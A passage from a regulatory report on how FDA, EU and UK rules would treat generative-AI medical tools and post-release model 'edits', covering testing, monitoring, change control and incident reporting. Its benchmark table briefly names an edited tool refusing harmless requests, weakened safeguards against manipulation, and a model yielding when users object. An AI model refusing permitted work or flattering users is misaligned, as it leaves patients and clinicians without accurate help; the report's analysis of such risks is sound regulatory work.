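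FDA would judge the output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make firm advice less directive. It would also look at whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. This could matter for an edit like the one by Tripathi and colleagues, which stops a model from giving in when a user objects. A tool that repeats its advice when challenged may be more accurate but also more directive than the unedited version.

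#### Testing before sale

FDA is considering an evaluation that resembles how doctors qualify. The maker would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in more realistic settings, with the amount of evidence depending on the risk. According to Innolitics, the paper specifies that the maker must test the final device as users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". Results for the unedited model would therefore not be enough.

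The paper proposes ten benchmark elements, from which a maker would choose those that suit its device. Several correspond to known failures of edits:

| Benchmark element | What FDA would want to examine | Possible problem with an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Too little and too much urgency | The edit makes urgent advice more common for everyone |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without needless refusals | The edit weakens safeguards or makes the tool refuse harmless requests |
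| Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | The edit makes the model insist on an old guideline |
| Calculations and measurements | Doses by weight and kidney function, unit conversions | The edit changes a number while the text still reads well |
| Reliability | Repeated runs, reworded questions and long conversations | The edit works only in the format used to tune it |
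| Patient groups | Differences by demographics, dialect and literacy | The gate fails to open for some users |

FDA lists five approaches to confirmation: testing on past patient inputs, running the tool silently in a live clinic, conversations with trained actors, clinician review of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study. Graders, whether people or language models, should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the device's model.

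#### Monitoring and changes to the model

The paper's most important question is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real answers, and checking for gradual loss of performance.

An edit suits this kind of monitoring better than most changes, because the maker can rerun the same question with the edit off and see what it changed. But monitoring finds rare errors only after the tool has given someone a wrong answer, so it can't replace testing beforehand for an edit that might occasionally hide a fatal drug interaction.

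FDA also asks how to handle changes after release. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's paper mentions changes to prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails as well as to models. This is further evidence that FDA does not equate the software with its weights. The options range from the maker recording a change in its own files to FDA authorising it before release. Change control plans are one way to handle expected changes.

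A separate question in the paper is how makers should detect updates to a model that another company supplies. Makers may not know how the supplier trained or evaluated the model (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). FDA suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential details that device makers could cite. Filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A file on an open model could help a reviewer understand the original model, but it would not cover an edit that another company added.

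#### What the paper leaves open

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to FDA's existing device classes. FDA also does not address whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing rules but the monitoring ideas may need new powers.

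Lenz also identifies a problem that arises before testing. Under the quality rules, makers derive their pass criteria from the device's design requirements, but the paper does not discuss how to write such requirements for software whose answers vary. The maker of an edit faces this problem because "more truthful" cannot be tested, and would need a requirement such as "misses no more than 2% of the interactions on this list."

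#### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Patients, healthcare providers and device companies were among those who responded (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce states the business view most clearly in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that makers of similar products would place them in the same position on the grid. It opposes using the grid as a new classification system and warns that sharp category lines would lead companies to design around them instead of the risks. It also wants FDA to test specific clinical tasks and avoid claims of general "competency".

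The Chamber argues, more debatably, that FDA should not presume a function is riskier just because patients use it, and should look at what happens between the output and the medical decision. That is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment, but less convincing for one that answers drug questions at home, where often no professional reviews the answer before the patient acts on it. The Chamber itself distinguishes the first kind of tool from one that recommends an immediate change of medication.

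Innolitics strongly favours moving the burden of proof from before sale to after it, arguing that a study before sale captures only one model version and one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. The firm has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its first point is sound, since a model, a prompt or a guideline can change soon after a study ends. Lenz doubts that FDA will accept this shift. FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use it.

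No draft guidance seems to have followed by early December 2026. An official told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. Covington expects a formal policy could take months or years, and notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later. Until then, the 2017 guidance on software changes and the 2025 guidance on change control plans still apply.

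### The European Union

Two EU laws can apply to the same tool. The Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, and the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds duties for high-risk AI. In its questions and answers on how the two laws fit together, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) says that a single notified body, an independent organisation that certifies medical devices, may assess a device under both.

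The Medical Device Regulation has no general exclusion like the American one for clinicians' decision support. Under Rule 11 of its Annex VIII, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Software in class IIa or higher must be assessed by a notified body. A tool that advises pharmacists on dangerous drug combinations could therefore avoid device regulation in the United States but need certification in Europe.

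#### Significant change under the Medical Device Regulation

This regulation uses the phrase "significant change" narrowly. Article 120 lets some devices that predate the regulation stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, as long as their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. The coordination group's guidance on this article, MDCG 2020-3, gives a changed algorithm as an example of a significant change. Few tools based on large language models are old enough for the article to apply to them.

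Newer devices come under Annex IX, which most makers use for certification. For the highest-risk devices, section 4.10 requires the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. A truthfulness edit is meant to affect performance, so it would almost certainly need approval. For lower classes, section 2.4 requires the maker to tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. Makers of these devices should ask the notified body about an edit before releasing it, since their contracts may require more than the regulation does.

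#### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Article 6 of the AI Act classifies a medical device as high-risk if it is or contains AI and requires assessment by a notified body. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change.

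The definition of a substantial modification refers to the whole AI system, so an edit could meet it without changing the weights. An unplanned edit could count if it affects accuracy or robustness, which are both requirements for high-risk systems. Planned changes are treated more favourably, as in the United States. If the provider describes the permitted edit strengths, the tests and the limits in its first assessment, a later adjustment within those limits should not be a substantial modification. The provider could use largely the same plan for both regulators, although the FDA's authorisation has no effect in Europe.

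A hospital that adds its own edit to a purchased tool may take on the maker's duties. Article 25 of the AI Act treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, and Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule for changes that may affect a device's compliance.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed applying the requirements through medical device law instead. Makers should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the Act's cut-off date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so adding an edit could subject an older tool to them.

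### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Under these regulations, software with a medical purpose is a device, but much of it falls in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

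In Britain, a maker that certifies its own tool has to reassess the tool and update its technical file when adding an edit. If an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, certified the tool, the maker has to consult that body about substantial changes. Britain has no separate AI law like the EU's.

The MHRA also plans to recognise change control plans. In 2023, it published five principles for these plans jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. A plan should be focused, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed to cover the device's whole life. The strength plan above is focused because it allows changes to only one setting, among a few tested values.

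### Reporting incidents

Manufacturers must report serious harm to the regulator by a fixed deadline under 21 CFR Part 803 in the United States and Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation in the EU. Great Britain has similar deadlines under regulations that took effect in June 2025.

| Event | United States | EU and Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury or worsening of health | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if the worsening was unexpected |
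| Danger to public health that needs urgent action | 5 working days | 2 days |

These deadlines run from when the maker learns of the event. US hospitals must separately report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days.

Near misses can also be reportable. US makers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, and the EU definition includes events that might have led to such harm. In the earlier penicillin example, the maker may have to report the event even if a pharmacist stops the order and the patient is unharmed.

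Under 21 CFR Part 806, a US maker that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally also has to report the correction to FDA within 10 working days. Switching off a dangerous edit at every hospital would probably count as such a correction, even though it takes seconds and doesn't change the hardware.

These duties apply only to medical devices. If a US tool for clinicians meets the four conditions for exclusion, the device rules don't require its maker to report errors. A hospital that buys such a tool should therefore put reporting duties and deadlines in the contract.

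### What all three ask makers to show

A maker that sells the pharmacy tool as a device in all three markets can use one set of documents for most of its case. Each regulator expects the maker to state who will use the tool and for what, and to show that the edited version is safe and performs as claimed for that use. Published results from another model, or tests of the same model without the edit, would not be enough to show this.

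Each regulator also expects a risk file that covers the harm an edit can cause as well as the harm it prevents. For the pharmacy tool, the file would list correct answers that the edit makes wrong and include evidence that the controls work. The records must be detailed enough for an inspector to see which version was in use on a given day.

The maker then has to assess every later change before release and explain why it did or did not seek approval. A good explanation would identify the answers that changed, the patients they could affect and the test results that justify the release. Saying that the weights did not change would be a poor explanation in any of the three.
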